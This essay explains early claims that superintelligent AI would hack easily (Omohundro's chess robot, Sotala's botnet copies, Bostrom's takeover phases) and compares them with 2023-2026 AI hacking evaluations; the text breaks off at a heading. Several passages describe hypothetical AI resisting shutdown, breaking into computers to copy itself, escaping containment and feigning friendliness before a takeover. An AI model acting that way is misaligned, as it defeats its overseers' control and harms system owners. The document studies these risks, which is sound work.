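# Early claims that AI would be a superhuman hacker, and how AI hacking ability has grown

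## What does hacking involve, and what would count as superhuman?

Hacking means gaining access to a computer system, or control over it, that the owner has not granted. Criminals do it for money, states do it to spy or sabotage, and security firms do it by invitation to find weak points before someone else does. Writers on superintelligence (a machine that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task) often assumed that such a machine would hack easily, but for years this was a guess about something nobody had built. Since about 2023, researchers have tested actual AI systems on hacking tasks, and the number of successes has risen very fast, especially in 2026.

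Whether the early claims were right depends partly on what "superhuman hacker" means. Hacking includes several kinds of work that require different skills, and "superhuman" could mean better than an ordinary professional or better than all humans combined.

### The stages of an attack

Security specialists usually describe an attack as a chain of stages. The best-known version comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses it to organise Google DeepMind's testing. It has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the tool), delivery, exploitation, installation of software that maintains access, command and control, and carrying out the intruder's goal. Defenders like this model because blocking one stage can stop the attack. Four broader stages work better for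 comparing machines with people, since each matches a skill more closely.

Hacking usually starts with finding a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Staff at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, spent two weeks using AI models to search a staging copy of their own research platform. The faults they found included a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

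The hacker then has to turn the flaw into an exploit, a working method or program that uses it to gain access or control. Outsiders tend to underrate this step. A crash shows that something is wrong with a program, but rarely gives an intruder access by itself. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* ranks the outcomes from triggering the flaw, to running unauthorised code on the target, to achieving an attacker's goal such as taking data.

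The first machine an intruder breaks into is seldom the one they want, so the next stage is moving through the network. The intruder learns its layout, collects passwords and goes from machine to machine until they reach, say, the customer database. Each step depends on the ones before it, and patience and good notes probably matter more here than brilliance.

Intruders also try to stay undetected throughout an attack, and how much this matters depends on their aim. A spy who is noticed in the first hour has failed, but a gang that plans to lock a company's files and demand a ransom will announce itself anyway. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases (Kutscher, 2026).

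### Zero-days, known flaws and stolen passwords

A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. A known vulnerability is public and usually has a fix, but some users have not installed it. A zero-day may be quite easy to exploit once somebody has found it, but Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding one can take months of expert research.

Known flaws take an attacker much less work to exploit, because the public notice shows roughly where to look, and they stay useful for weeks. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, drawing on the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time to install a fix has lengthened from an already slow 32 days. Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster. Kutscher gives the mean time to exploit a vulnerability as an estimated minus seven days, so attackers now routinely begin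 exploiting flaws before the fix comes out.

Many intruders don't need a software flaw. Exploited vulnerabilities opened 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which gives the study period as November 2024 to October 2025, reports that they overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Mandiant's figure for 2025 is 32%, followed by voice phishing (telephoning staff and talking them into granting access) at 11%. So about two thirds of intrusions began without an exploit, and the remaining third includes both known flaws and zero-days. In cloud systems, according to Mandiant figures reported by SecurityWeek, voice phishing started 23% of intrusions, stolen credentials 16% and exploits only 6%.

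An AI system could be superhuman at one part of hacking and useless at another. For example, it could be the best in the world at finding zero-days but useless at persuading a help desk to reset a password, or the reverse. In the summer of 2026, models from four large developers reached real-world systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

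### What an agent is

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software repeatedly runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results, which the model uses to write its next command. The tools can be simple. In one test that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes, the agent had a command line, the programming language Python and a way to submit its answer.

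The surrounding software is called a scaffold, and it can greatly affect how well a model hacks. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in three scaffolds on the same university network and scored it against ten human professionals. Their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that assigns jobs to sub-agents and a separate module that checks the findings. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in OpenAI's Codex, and none when run in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold.

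Testers also set a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a budget of 2.5 million tokens for short tasks, deliberately kept low so that results stay comparable over the years, and up to 100 million for long ones. A score therefore depends on the scaffold and the budget as well as the model, and a low score may only mean that the testers' setup kept the model from performing at its best.

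### Four kinds of test

Capture-the-flag tasks are the oldest and most common kind of test. Each is a self-contained security puzzle, which the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string. Cybench, a widely used set, takes its puzzles from four human competitions and measures their difficulty by how long the first human team needed, which Yan gives as 2 minutes to about 25 hours. AISI similarly uses expert working time to calculate a model's cyber time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Puzzles are easy to repeat and score, but the solver knows that each has an answer because somebody planted the flaw. Even the hardest ones test skills in isolation, as AISI notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Lin and colleagues' results show how much this leaves out. On Cybench, GPT-5 did about as well in the CyAgent scaffold (45.9%) as in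 ARTEMIS (48.6%), but on the live network it came last with CyAgent and mid-field with ARTEMIS.

Tests on real software are less artificial. BountyBench, described by Stanford AI Lab, uses 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485, and it scores detecting, exploiting and patching flaws separately. Those flaws are already documented, though, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, presents a stricter design in *FrontierCyber*. It uses current products with their defences switched on, and there are no planted flaws or hints about where to look. Success on such a test is strong evidence of hacking ability, since it can mean finding a flaw that the product's own engineers missed. Failure is harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and none in the "Elite" tier,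 according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, but the tiers are based on predicted difficulty, and without planted flaws nobody can be sure that every target has a way in.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker must complete many linked steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one that AISI built, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps in 9 milestones and ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Unlike puzzles, ranges test whether an agent can keep to a plan over a long operation, but they are poor tests of stealth. In "The Last Ones", nobody defends the network and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. A newer range, Zero Energy, which AISI introduced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls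 and no planted attack route. Its gaps, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), include the lack of a security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack, and the lack of real users, which leaves the attacker nobody to deceive. AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' safeguards (the training and filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks) switched off, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

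The most realistic kind of test is a live penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a real organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Lin and colleagues ran one at a university with about 8,000 machines in scope, and paid ten professionals $2,000 each for at least ten hours' work. However, the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for work that usually takes one or two weeks, and ten people are too few for firm statistics. The university fixed the flaws afterwards, so nobody can rerun the test under the same conditions.

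### Superhuman compared with whom?

At least four standards are in use, often without anyone saying which:

- better than a typical professional
- better than the best individual
- better than the best team or state agency, with its division of labour, its private stock of exploits and its ability to spend a year on one target
- better than the rest of civilisation combined, which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's threshold for a "superpower", as the reading guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises it

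The available tests cover the lower standards on this list much better than the higher ones. A live test with hired professionals allows a direct comparison with a typical one. Competition results give some evidence of how AI compares with very good individuals and teams, at least on puzzles. State agencies do not publish their scores, so a claim that AI has passed them relies on inference. No test could establish that an AI is better than everyone else combined. That standard also changes over time, because everyone else has AI too. Even a brilliant model would struggle to meet it while on general sale, because other people could use the same model.

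Whether a system counts as superhuman can also depend on the stage of the attack. Suppose a system reads the code of a popular mail server overnight and finds forty flaws, where a typical professional finds two in a week. Inside a company's network, the same system probes every machine at once, and the security staff cut it off within six minutes, where the professional would have lasted a fortnight. The system is far better than the professional at finding vulnerabilities but far worse at staying undetected. Averaging the two results would be pointless, because the system's usefulness depends on the task. It is already superhuman for someone who only wants flaws to pass on to human colleagues, but it would be a liability in a long spying operation.

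Actual results show some of this unevenness. On Irregular's shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% in evasion. These are success rates on particular tasks, not comparisons with people, so they don't show whether the model is above or below human level in each area. In the live test, 80% of the professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because reaching it required using a graphical interface. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers wouldn't load its page.

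ARTEMIS came second overall, behind the best of the ten professionals and ahead of the other nine. That ranking depends on Lin and colleagues' own scoring formula, which gives each flaw points for technical complexity and adds between 1 and 8 for severity. On complexity alone, ARTEMIS would have come third. It seems to have beaten a typical professional over ten hours on that network.

### Speed and cost are separate from skill

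Skill is whether an attacker can do something at all. A success rate doesn't show how long that takes or how much each attempt costs. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, each solved Zero Energy in every completed run. But according to Zorz, the median solve took the older model 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the newer model's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Mixing up the quantities can make a system look better than it is. The summary of the live test mentions both second place and a price of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester, but the second-place result and the $18 price come from different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second combined several companies' models and cost $59 an hour. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and came seventh.

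An attacker with little skill can still do a lot of damage if each attempt is cheap. The expected cost of one successful break-in is the cost per attempt divided by the chance of success. If a mediocre agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred tries, each success costs $1,000 on average. An expert team that charged $20,000 per attempt and succeeded half the time would cost $40,000 per success. Rodriguez and colleagues argued in 2025 that the main danger from AI was a sharp drop in the cost of stages that used to demand time and expertise. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point in November 2026. He attributed the risk to the scale at which attackers can now find and use long-tolerated flaws, not to new ways of attacking (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

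Making many cheap attempts works only for an attacker who does not much mind which victim it gets. Against one particular well-defended target, the chance of success at a given level of skill may be zero, in which case more attempts only produce more failures, each of which may alert the defenders.

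## What did writers before 2015 say an AI would be able to do?

Before 2015, very few people wrote seriously about what a superintelligent machine might do, and many of them worked together. Several belonged to the Singularity Institute, a small charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its chief executive, Luke Muehlhauser, told Reddit users in 2012 that fewer than five people were doing serious technical research full time on making such machines safe. These writers cited one another constantly, so a claim that appears in five of their papers may rest on only one argument.

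These writers also shared a premise that the mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a better successor, which would build a better one again. Good called the resulting rapid rise in machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion". Much of what these writers said about hacking concerns a machine produced by such an explosion, and nobody had anything like it to test.

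The idea of an AI hacker appeared first in fiction. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program to break into other people's mainframes, and it spreads from machine to machine until it becomes intelligent. In later non-fiction, the AI usually becomes intelligent first and can hack as a result. In Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981), hackers discover that their mysterious rival is a government security program that somebody left running. In his *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers wake an ancient superintelligence in an archive, and it takes over computers, civilisations and minds. Vinge was also a mathematician and computer scientist, and Yudkowsky and others cited his 1993 essay on machines smarter than people. Muehlhauser, however, told the Reddit users that he hadn't been able to read fiction for years.

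### Yudkowsky's scenarios needed little hacking

Yudkowsky is probably the writer people most associate with AI takeover, but hacking plays only a small part in his best-known early scenario. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is mainly about how to give a machine benevolent goals. Later writers cite it for the "hard takeoff". Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) describes this as an AI gaining advantages so fast that it dominates before people can react. The description does not specify what those advantages are.

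In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published in 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the word "superintelligence" made people picture something very good at chess or abstract mathematics. He thought they forgot that it might also be superhumanly persuasive, or far better than people at manipulating social situations and forming long-term strategies.

In Yudkowsky's takeover story, the AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom DNA from commercial laboratories, and pays someone to mix the delivered materials or tricks them into doing it. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones until the AI can manufacture anything. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week, and said he was imagining it. He compared the way the AI uses one capability to gain the next to the way an intruder combines several weak vulnerabilities to take full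 control of a computer. The AI in the story needs email, money and a gullible helper, but it doesn't need an exploit. Evidence about AI hacking is therefore relevant only to secondary details of the scenario, such as how the AI gets the money or the internet connection.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) were even vaguer in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that superintelligent AIs with access to "pervasive data networks and autonomous robotics" could transform their surroundings, for example by harvesting all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. They assumed the AIs would have this access. They argued that the change could be sudden because the first AI that could do AI research as well as a person might reach superintelligence before anyone had safety measures ready, especially if there was plenty of spare hardware to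 run fast copies. They mentioned computer security once, in a list of fields whose tools might help researchers model the risk.

### The chess robot that would try

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the plainest early statement that an AI would hack. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he asked the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being switched off and "will also try to break into other machines and copy itself".

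Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. He argued that a chess robot would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't play chess when it is off. He also argued that nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more resources, which include other people's computers. In later papers he gave the example of a chess robot that learns about the internet and might realise that it could play better by running programs on internet-connected computers. The robot would give no weight to the interests of the computers' owners, but it would not be hostile to them.

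Omohundro said very little about how good the robot would be at breaking in. His claim was about its motive, and would hold even if every attempt failed. He came closest to a claim about skill when he discussed whether programmers could stop an AI from rewriting itself, perhaps by using the operating system to block access to its own code. He thought this wouldn't work for long on a truly intelligent system, which would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. By 2014 he had gone further, warning that the existing computing infrastructure would be vulnerable to systems with such drives. Neither remark specifies a level of ability that could be tested. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who reviewed famous predictions about AI, classified his case in *AI prediction case study 5* as resting on philosophical argument and expert judgement.

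Even the claim about motive needs a condition. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked when a powerful AI would choose conflict over cooperation, and proposed that it depends on how much the AI expects to get from each. Suppose that it values cooperation at C, a successful attack at S and a failed attack at F, and that an attack succeeds with probability p. Attacking is the better choice if

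pS + (1 − p)F > C, that is, if p > (C − F) / (S − F).

If an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed attack at 0 and cooperation at 60, it attacks once it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. Shulman suggested building systems that people could satisfy with few resources. In the example, that might raise the value of cooperation to 95, and the AI would then cooperate unless it was more than 95% sure of winning. He also suggested that people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between an AI's payoffs from cooperation and from a successful attack.

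If the attack is a break-in, p depends heavily on hacking skill, so whether an AI would try depends partly on whether it would succeed. An AI that is bad at hacking might leave other people's computers alone for years, then start breaking into them once it improved, without any change in its goals.

### Sotala's 12,000 copies

Sotala was one of the few writers to give figures. In *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, Sotala (2010) noted that a human worker takes decades to raise and train, while a digital mind can copy itself as soon as it has hardware to run on. An AI might buy this hardware, he wrote, or acquire it illegally through botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have taken over and control remotely. One study he cited put the effective size of botnets at no more than a few thousand machines in most cases, and another put the largest at 350,000.

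Two years later he turned these figures into an estimate. For the power of an ordinary computer he used Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. It had 290,000 active machines, which together performed about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 3.4 billion each. Sotala assumed that future computers would be a hundred times as powerful, that the AI would control a botnet of 350,000 of them, and that one mind would need 10^13 operations a second:

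10^15 ÷ 290,000 × 100 × 350,000 ÷ 10^13 ≈ 12,000

Sotala estimated that one AI could run about 12,000 copies of itself on stolen computers, and he called the estimate relatively conservative. He presumed that the AI "couldn't hack into more computers than the best malware practitioners of today", so the calculation doesn't depend on superhuman hacking. The danger comes from what the AI does with the computers. A human criminal could use the same botnet to send spam, but an AI could use it to run thousands of copies of itself as workers.

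Still, equalling the best criminals is a substantial assumption. As a standard for "superhuman", it is higher than matching the typical professional, and Sotala used it as a starting point without arguing that an AI would reach it.

The answer is also very sensitive to the other inputs. His paper quotes estimates of the computing power a mind needs that range over many orders of magnitude, with the highest for "uploads", detailed simulations of a particular human brain. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

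| Assumption changed | Number of copies |
|---|---|
| None (Sotala's own figures) | about 12,000 |
| The botnet has 3,000 machines | about 100 |
| Computers are no faster than in 2012 | about 120 |
| A mind needs 10^14 operations a second | about 1,200 |
| A mind needs 10^11 operations a second | about 1.2 million |
| The mind is an upload and needs 10^18 operations a second | none (about an eighth of one) |

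The formula behind Sotala's 2012 figure also leaves out the bandwidth needed between the stolen computers. Under Sotala's assumptions, each computer supplies about 3.4 × 10^11 operations a second, so a single mind has to be spread over 29 of them, in different homes and offices, linked by ordinary internet connections. Whether it could think at a useful speed depends on how much data its parts need to exchange. Sotala had written in 2010 that the bandwidth an AI would need to coordinate its copies was difficult to estimate.

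He didn't think crime was necessary, either. If the law let digital minds own property, or if they worked through a front company, they could earn money and rent computers. Copying would then be profitable as long as each new copy earned more than it cost to run.

### "Everywhere moments later"

The boldest claim about speed, attributed to Muehlhauser, is that a superhuman machine might start out in a server cluster, but once somebody plugs it into the internet, "it will be everywhere moments later". A critic quoted the claim in an online argument in about 2014 as an example of an extreme view. The quotation appears neither in the 2012 Reddit session nor in a later interview, io9's *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won’t kill us?*, so its original date and context are uncertain.

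Muehlhauser made a similar claim on Reddit. He expected software to be the bottleneck for AI. By the time somebody solved that problem, he argued, there would be so much cheap computing power available that an AI could make a billion copies of itself and outdo the whole human population "almost literally overnight". That is about 80,000 times as many copies as Sotala estimated, because Sotala counted the computers in one botnet and Muehlhauser counted spare computers worldwide. Muehlhauser didn't say whether the AI would hack these computers, rent them or already have them.

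When another user suggested that a superhuman AI would soon break out of any containment, Muehlhauser agreed that this was a very serious concern. He doubted that anyone could show a containment system to be safe enough, but thought such systems worth some research. The reasons he gave in the io9 interview were only partly about computer security. He said the AI's owner would have a strong incentive to let it out, since it could make them billions on the stock market, and that even if the leading project was careful, the next five might not be. He also thought that humans couldn't contain a superhuman intelligence indefinitely, because people can be manipulated and there may be ways out that nobody has thought of.

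None of this was a prediction that a superhuman hacker would arrive soon. Muehlhauser thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive around 2060, but that it could come much earlier or later. His list on Reddit of narrow skills at which programs already beat people included Scrabble and detecting underwater mines, but not hacking. When he described how machines might defeat humanity, he had them use an engineered biological virus.

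"Everywhere" could mean that the AI controls a large number of computers or that it runs on them. To control them, it only needs to send each one a small program that opens a back door, which takes seconds. To run on them, it has to send much more data. A one-terabyte mind would need about nine days to cross a connection of 10 megabits a second, however clever it was. People who defended the sentence online mostly had the first meaning in mind, and they took "moments" loosely, as minutes or hours.

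The documentary film-maker James Barrat brought these arguments to a wider audience in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013). *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt that io9 published, deals with the intelligence explosion. The book opens with an AI looking for a way out after its makers have disconnected it from the internet. Barrat relied heavily on Omohundro for the machine's motives. In a later chapter he discussed what people had done with the malware of the time, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and what an AI might do with such tools. He didn't offer a separate measure of how well an AI would hack.

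### Bostrom's hacking superpower

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to gain control of the world, and called them superpowers. One is hacking, which he described as finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems. The others are strategy, social manipulation, technology research, economic productivity and improving the AI's own intelligence. He counted an ability as a superpower only if the AI was better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

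The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* lists what an AI could use hacking to do, including stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control. It also summarises Bostrom's takeover scenario, which has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that gradually gets better at helping them improve it. In the second, the AI does most of the improving itself and an intelligence explosion follows, during which it may develop any superpowers it still lacks. In the third, it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly while it makes a long-term plan and, if necessary, escapes. In the fourth, it acts openly and may begin by killing everyone who could oppose it.

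Hacking matters most in the secret phase of Bostrom's scenario. An AI on an isolated computer could use security holes to get out, and once on the internet it could take over more hardware. In the last phase it might also hack into weapons, though Bostrom put more emphasis on new weapons that the AI would design itself.

The AI could achieve almost everything on the list of uses without hacking. It could escape through social manipulation, by talking its guards into connecting it, and it could earn money for hardware through economic productivity. So the scenario still works if the AI is a mediocre hacker, provided that it is exceptional at something else. Hacking ability alone may not be enough, because an AI could out-hack the rest of the world and still have no workable plan for what to do afterwards.

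Bostrom expected that different AIs might have very different skills, and thought that a few strong skills could produce others. An AI that was excellent at AI research, for example, could give itself the social skills it lacked. An AI might therefore have the hacking superpower from the start, acquire it during an intelligence explosion, or never have it. Bostrom defined a threshold for this superpower, but didn't predict that any AI would pass it before such an explosion.

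### Four claims of different strength

These texts make at least four claims, some stronger than others. Readers often treat these claims as a single prediction that AI would be a superhuman hacker.

| Claim | Who made it | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| The AI would try to break into computers | Omohundro, Shulman, Barrat | Omohundro expected it of almost any powerful system without careful design. Shulman made it depend on the AI's prospects. Barrat passed on Omohundro's argument. |
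| It would match the best human hackers | Sotala | A cautious assumption in a calculation |
| It would exceed everyone else combined | Bostrom | A possibility, most likely after an intelligence explosion |
| It would succeed almost at once | Muehlhauser | A flat statement in the "moments later" sentence, whose origin is uncertain |

Yudkowsky's view doesn't fit any of the rows well. He expected an AI to take over extremely fast, but the scenario he described in most detail relied on biology and persuasion.

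The claim in the last row is separate from the one above it. An AI could be better at hacking than everyone else combined and still need months to get into a particular network, while a program with modest skill could spread very fast if enough computers had the same unpatched flaw. Someone might reasonably accept the first two claims, doubt the third, and think the fourth depends mostly on how secure the world's software is.

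The claims are also worded very broadly. Omohundro's robot tries to "break into" machines and Sotala's mind "hacks into" them, which could mean anything from guessing a password to discovering a zero-day. Bostrom's description is more specific, separating finding flaws from exploiting them. It doesn't mention moving through a network or staying undetected, although an AI preparing in secret would need to do both.

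## Why did they expect hacking to be easy, and what did critics reply?

Few of the early writers argued at length that a superintelligent machine would find hacking easy. Most treated it as obvious and moved on to what the machine would do next. Still, their papers and the online arguments around them contain a case with five premises:

- Software holds a large supply of flaws that nobody has found.
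- A machine could perceive program code as directly as people perceive objects.
- Speed and copying would multiply whatever skill the machine had.
- An attacker needs one opening, while a defender has to close them all.
- The defenders would still be people, working about as well as they do now.

No single author put all five together. Some of the best objections came from security researchers who weren't thinking about AI at all.

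### Are vulnerabilities dense or sparse?

In 2014 Dan Geer, head of security at In-Q-Tel, a venture-capital firm that invests for the CIA, explained why it matters whether software vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense". Fixing one vulnerability makes an intruder's job noticeably harder if the program has six, but changes nothing if it has six thousand. The early writers on AI assumed that vulnerabilities were dense, or at least numerous, because even a brilliant hacker can't exploit flaws that don't exist.

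In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the engineer Eric Rescorla made what he believed was the first attempt to settle the question with data. He reasoned that each release of a program ships with a fixed number of flaws, N, so discoveries should slow down as people find and fix them. In the simplest model, researchers find N × b × e^(−bt) flaws a month at time t, where b measures how quickly they find the remaining flaws. If the supply of flaws is effectively endless, the rate stays flat.

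Rescorla took 1,678 vulnerabilities in widely used programs from a public database and looked up the release dates of the affected versions. He examined four releases closely, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 known flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. None showed a reliable decline in discoveries. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers had introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. The pooled data suggested that half the flaws would be found in about two and a half years, though he knew that pooling would exaggerate the decline. He couldn't rule out that the supply of undiscovered flaws wasn't shrinking at all.

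He concluded that hunting for flaws might not be worth the effort, because publishing one also tells attackers about it. Let P be the cost of the break-ins that follow publication, S the extra cost if criminals find the flaw first and use it secretly, and p the chance that they would find it. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

p(S + P) > P, that is, if p > P / (S + P).

With P at 100 and S at 10, p has to be above 91% for disclosure to be better than keeping quiet. If vulnerabilities are dense, two people will rarely find the same one, so p is close to zero and it is better to keep quiet. But Rescorla was estimating p for human searchers. An AI that could find most of the flaws in a program would push p towards 1, so keeping quiet would not protect anyone.

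Other researchers got mixed results. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found that the operating system OpenBSD was running out of old flaws, although his later analysis of a larger data set showed a slower decline that began later. *Software Security Economics* (2012) found no evidence that the rate of fixes was falling in the three systems it examined.

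The security writer Bruce Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, took a middle position, arguing that vulnerabilities seem plentiful but some are much easier to find than others. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently discovered it within two days of each other. That would be very unlikely if there were an enormous number of flaws and people found them at random. It suggests that searchers with similar tools and habits tend to find the same flaws.

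Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough that the US government could buy all those on the market and have them fixed. *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (Schneier, 2015) describes his proposal to estimate their number the way biologists count frogs in a pond. Suppose two teams examine the same program independently. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 30, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100. If only one flaw is on both lists, the estimate rises to 600.

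Readers quickly objected that some flaws are easier to find than others, so both teams will list the easy ones and the estimate will come out too low. One reader made the more basic objection that how hard a flaw is to find depends on the tools of the day, and new tools keep turning hard ones into easy ones. On this view, the number of discoverable flaws depends on who is looking, which is roughly what the early writers on AI assumed.

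AI has since reopened the dispute. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, led to 22 security fixes in one version of the Firefox browser. An early version of Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes two Firefox versions later. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could at last find them all. He may be right, but the jump from 22 to 271 isn't evidence for it. When few bugs remain, a second search should find fewer than the first. Here the second model was better and may have covered more code, so the counts depend as much on the models as on the number of bugs in Firefox.

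*Cybersecurity after Mythos* (2026) also argues that the supply of flaws is finite, using a different case. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which some commentators took as a sign that the supply is endless. The essay argues that if it were, the model should have found about a thousand flaws of that age. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, doubts that anyone can ever fix every flaw, because no program contains an exact description of what its users want, and modern programs depend on other organisations' code, which their own developers can't inspect.

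The early argument needs enough undiscovered flaws to reward a better searcher, not an endless supply, and there now seem to be enough. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that people had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025.

But a large supply of flaws doesn't by itself make hacking easy. A 2014 reply to Geer on a security mailing list, *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, estimated that the industry caught about 30 zero-day exploits in use each year, leaving aside web applications. It said this was tiny compared with the number of attacks in which somebody simply opens a malicious file. In July 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws AI had found. A machine could therefore have broken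 into many computers in 2014 without finding a new flaw, and one that finds thousands of new flaws still has to exploit them.

### The codic cortex

People have nothing for software comparable to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. The visual cortex picks out what stays the same when the light reaching the eye changes, so a blue cup looks blue under both a yellow lamp and a red one. People read software line by line, and no diagram shows more than a small part of a large program.

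In 2007 Yudkowsky suggested that a machine could have a "codic cortex", a part of its mind designed to perceive code as the visual cortex perceives the physical world. Sotala illustrated the idea with two programs for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds a number by calling itself to find the previous two, and so on down to the start of the sequence. An iterative program begins at the start and keeps adding the last two numbers. The programs look different, and a beginner may need a while to see that they always give the same answer, while a mind with a codic cortex would see it at a glance.

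Sotala presented this as speculation and didn't apply it to hacking, but it could apply there. Programmers repeat the same mistakes in different words across thousands of programs. A mind that could ignore the differences in wording might recognise a mistake the way people recognise a face.

The Fibonacci example also shows why this might be less useful than it sounds. To get the number at position 30, the simple recursive program makes about 2.7 million calls, while the iterative one needs about 30 additions. The two programs are mathematically equivalent, but an attacker could make a server running the recursive version stop responding with a request that the iterative version would answer instantly. Security often depends on details that a summary of what a program does leaves out, so a codic cortex would have to perceive code at several levels at once.

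No procedure, even a superintelligence's, can decide for every possible pair of programs whether they do the same thing. This mathematical limit is a weak objection in practice, because a machine could fail on contrived cases and still be superb on the programs people actually write.

One critic at the time argued online that automatic analysis tools worked on small programs but needed far too much computing power for a whole operating system, and saw no reason why an AI wouldn't have the same problem. Others replied that an intruder needs only one flaw, so they don't have to check the whole system. They pointed to a paper whose method had found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the core of Linux.

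Nobody has deliberately built a codic cortex. Today's language models learn code largely as they learn other text, yet they have become very good at finding flaws. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting*, quotes a description of Opus 4.6 working much as a human researcher would, for example by studying past fixes to find similar bugs that hadn't been fixed. LWN's *Firefox* quotes Mozilla's engineers as saying they had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't, and had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

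That is roughly what very fast, very good reading would produce, whereas a new sense for code should turn up some flaws that no person could have spotted. Training may have created something like a codic cortex inside these models, and lists of bugs can't rule that out. But the models' success shows that a machine can equal good human researchers at this work without anyone designing a codic cortex for it.

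### Speed and copying

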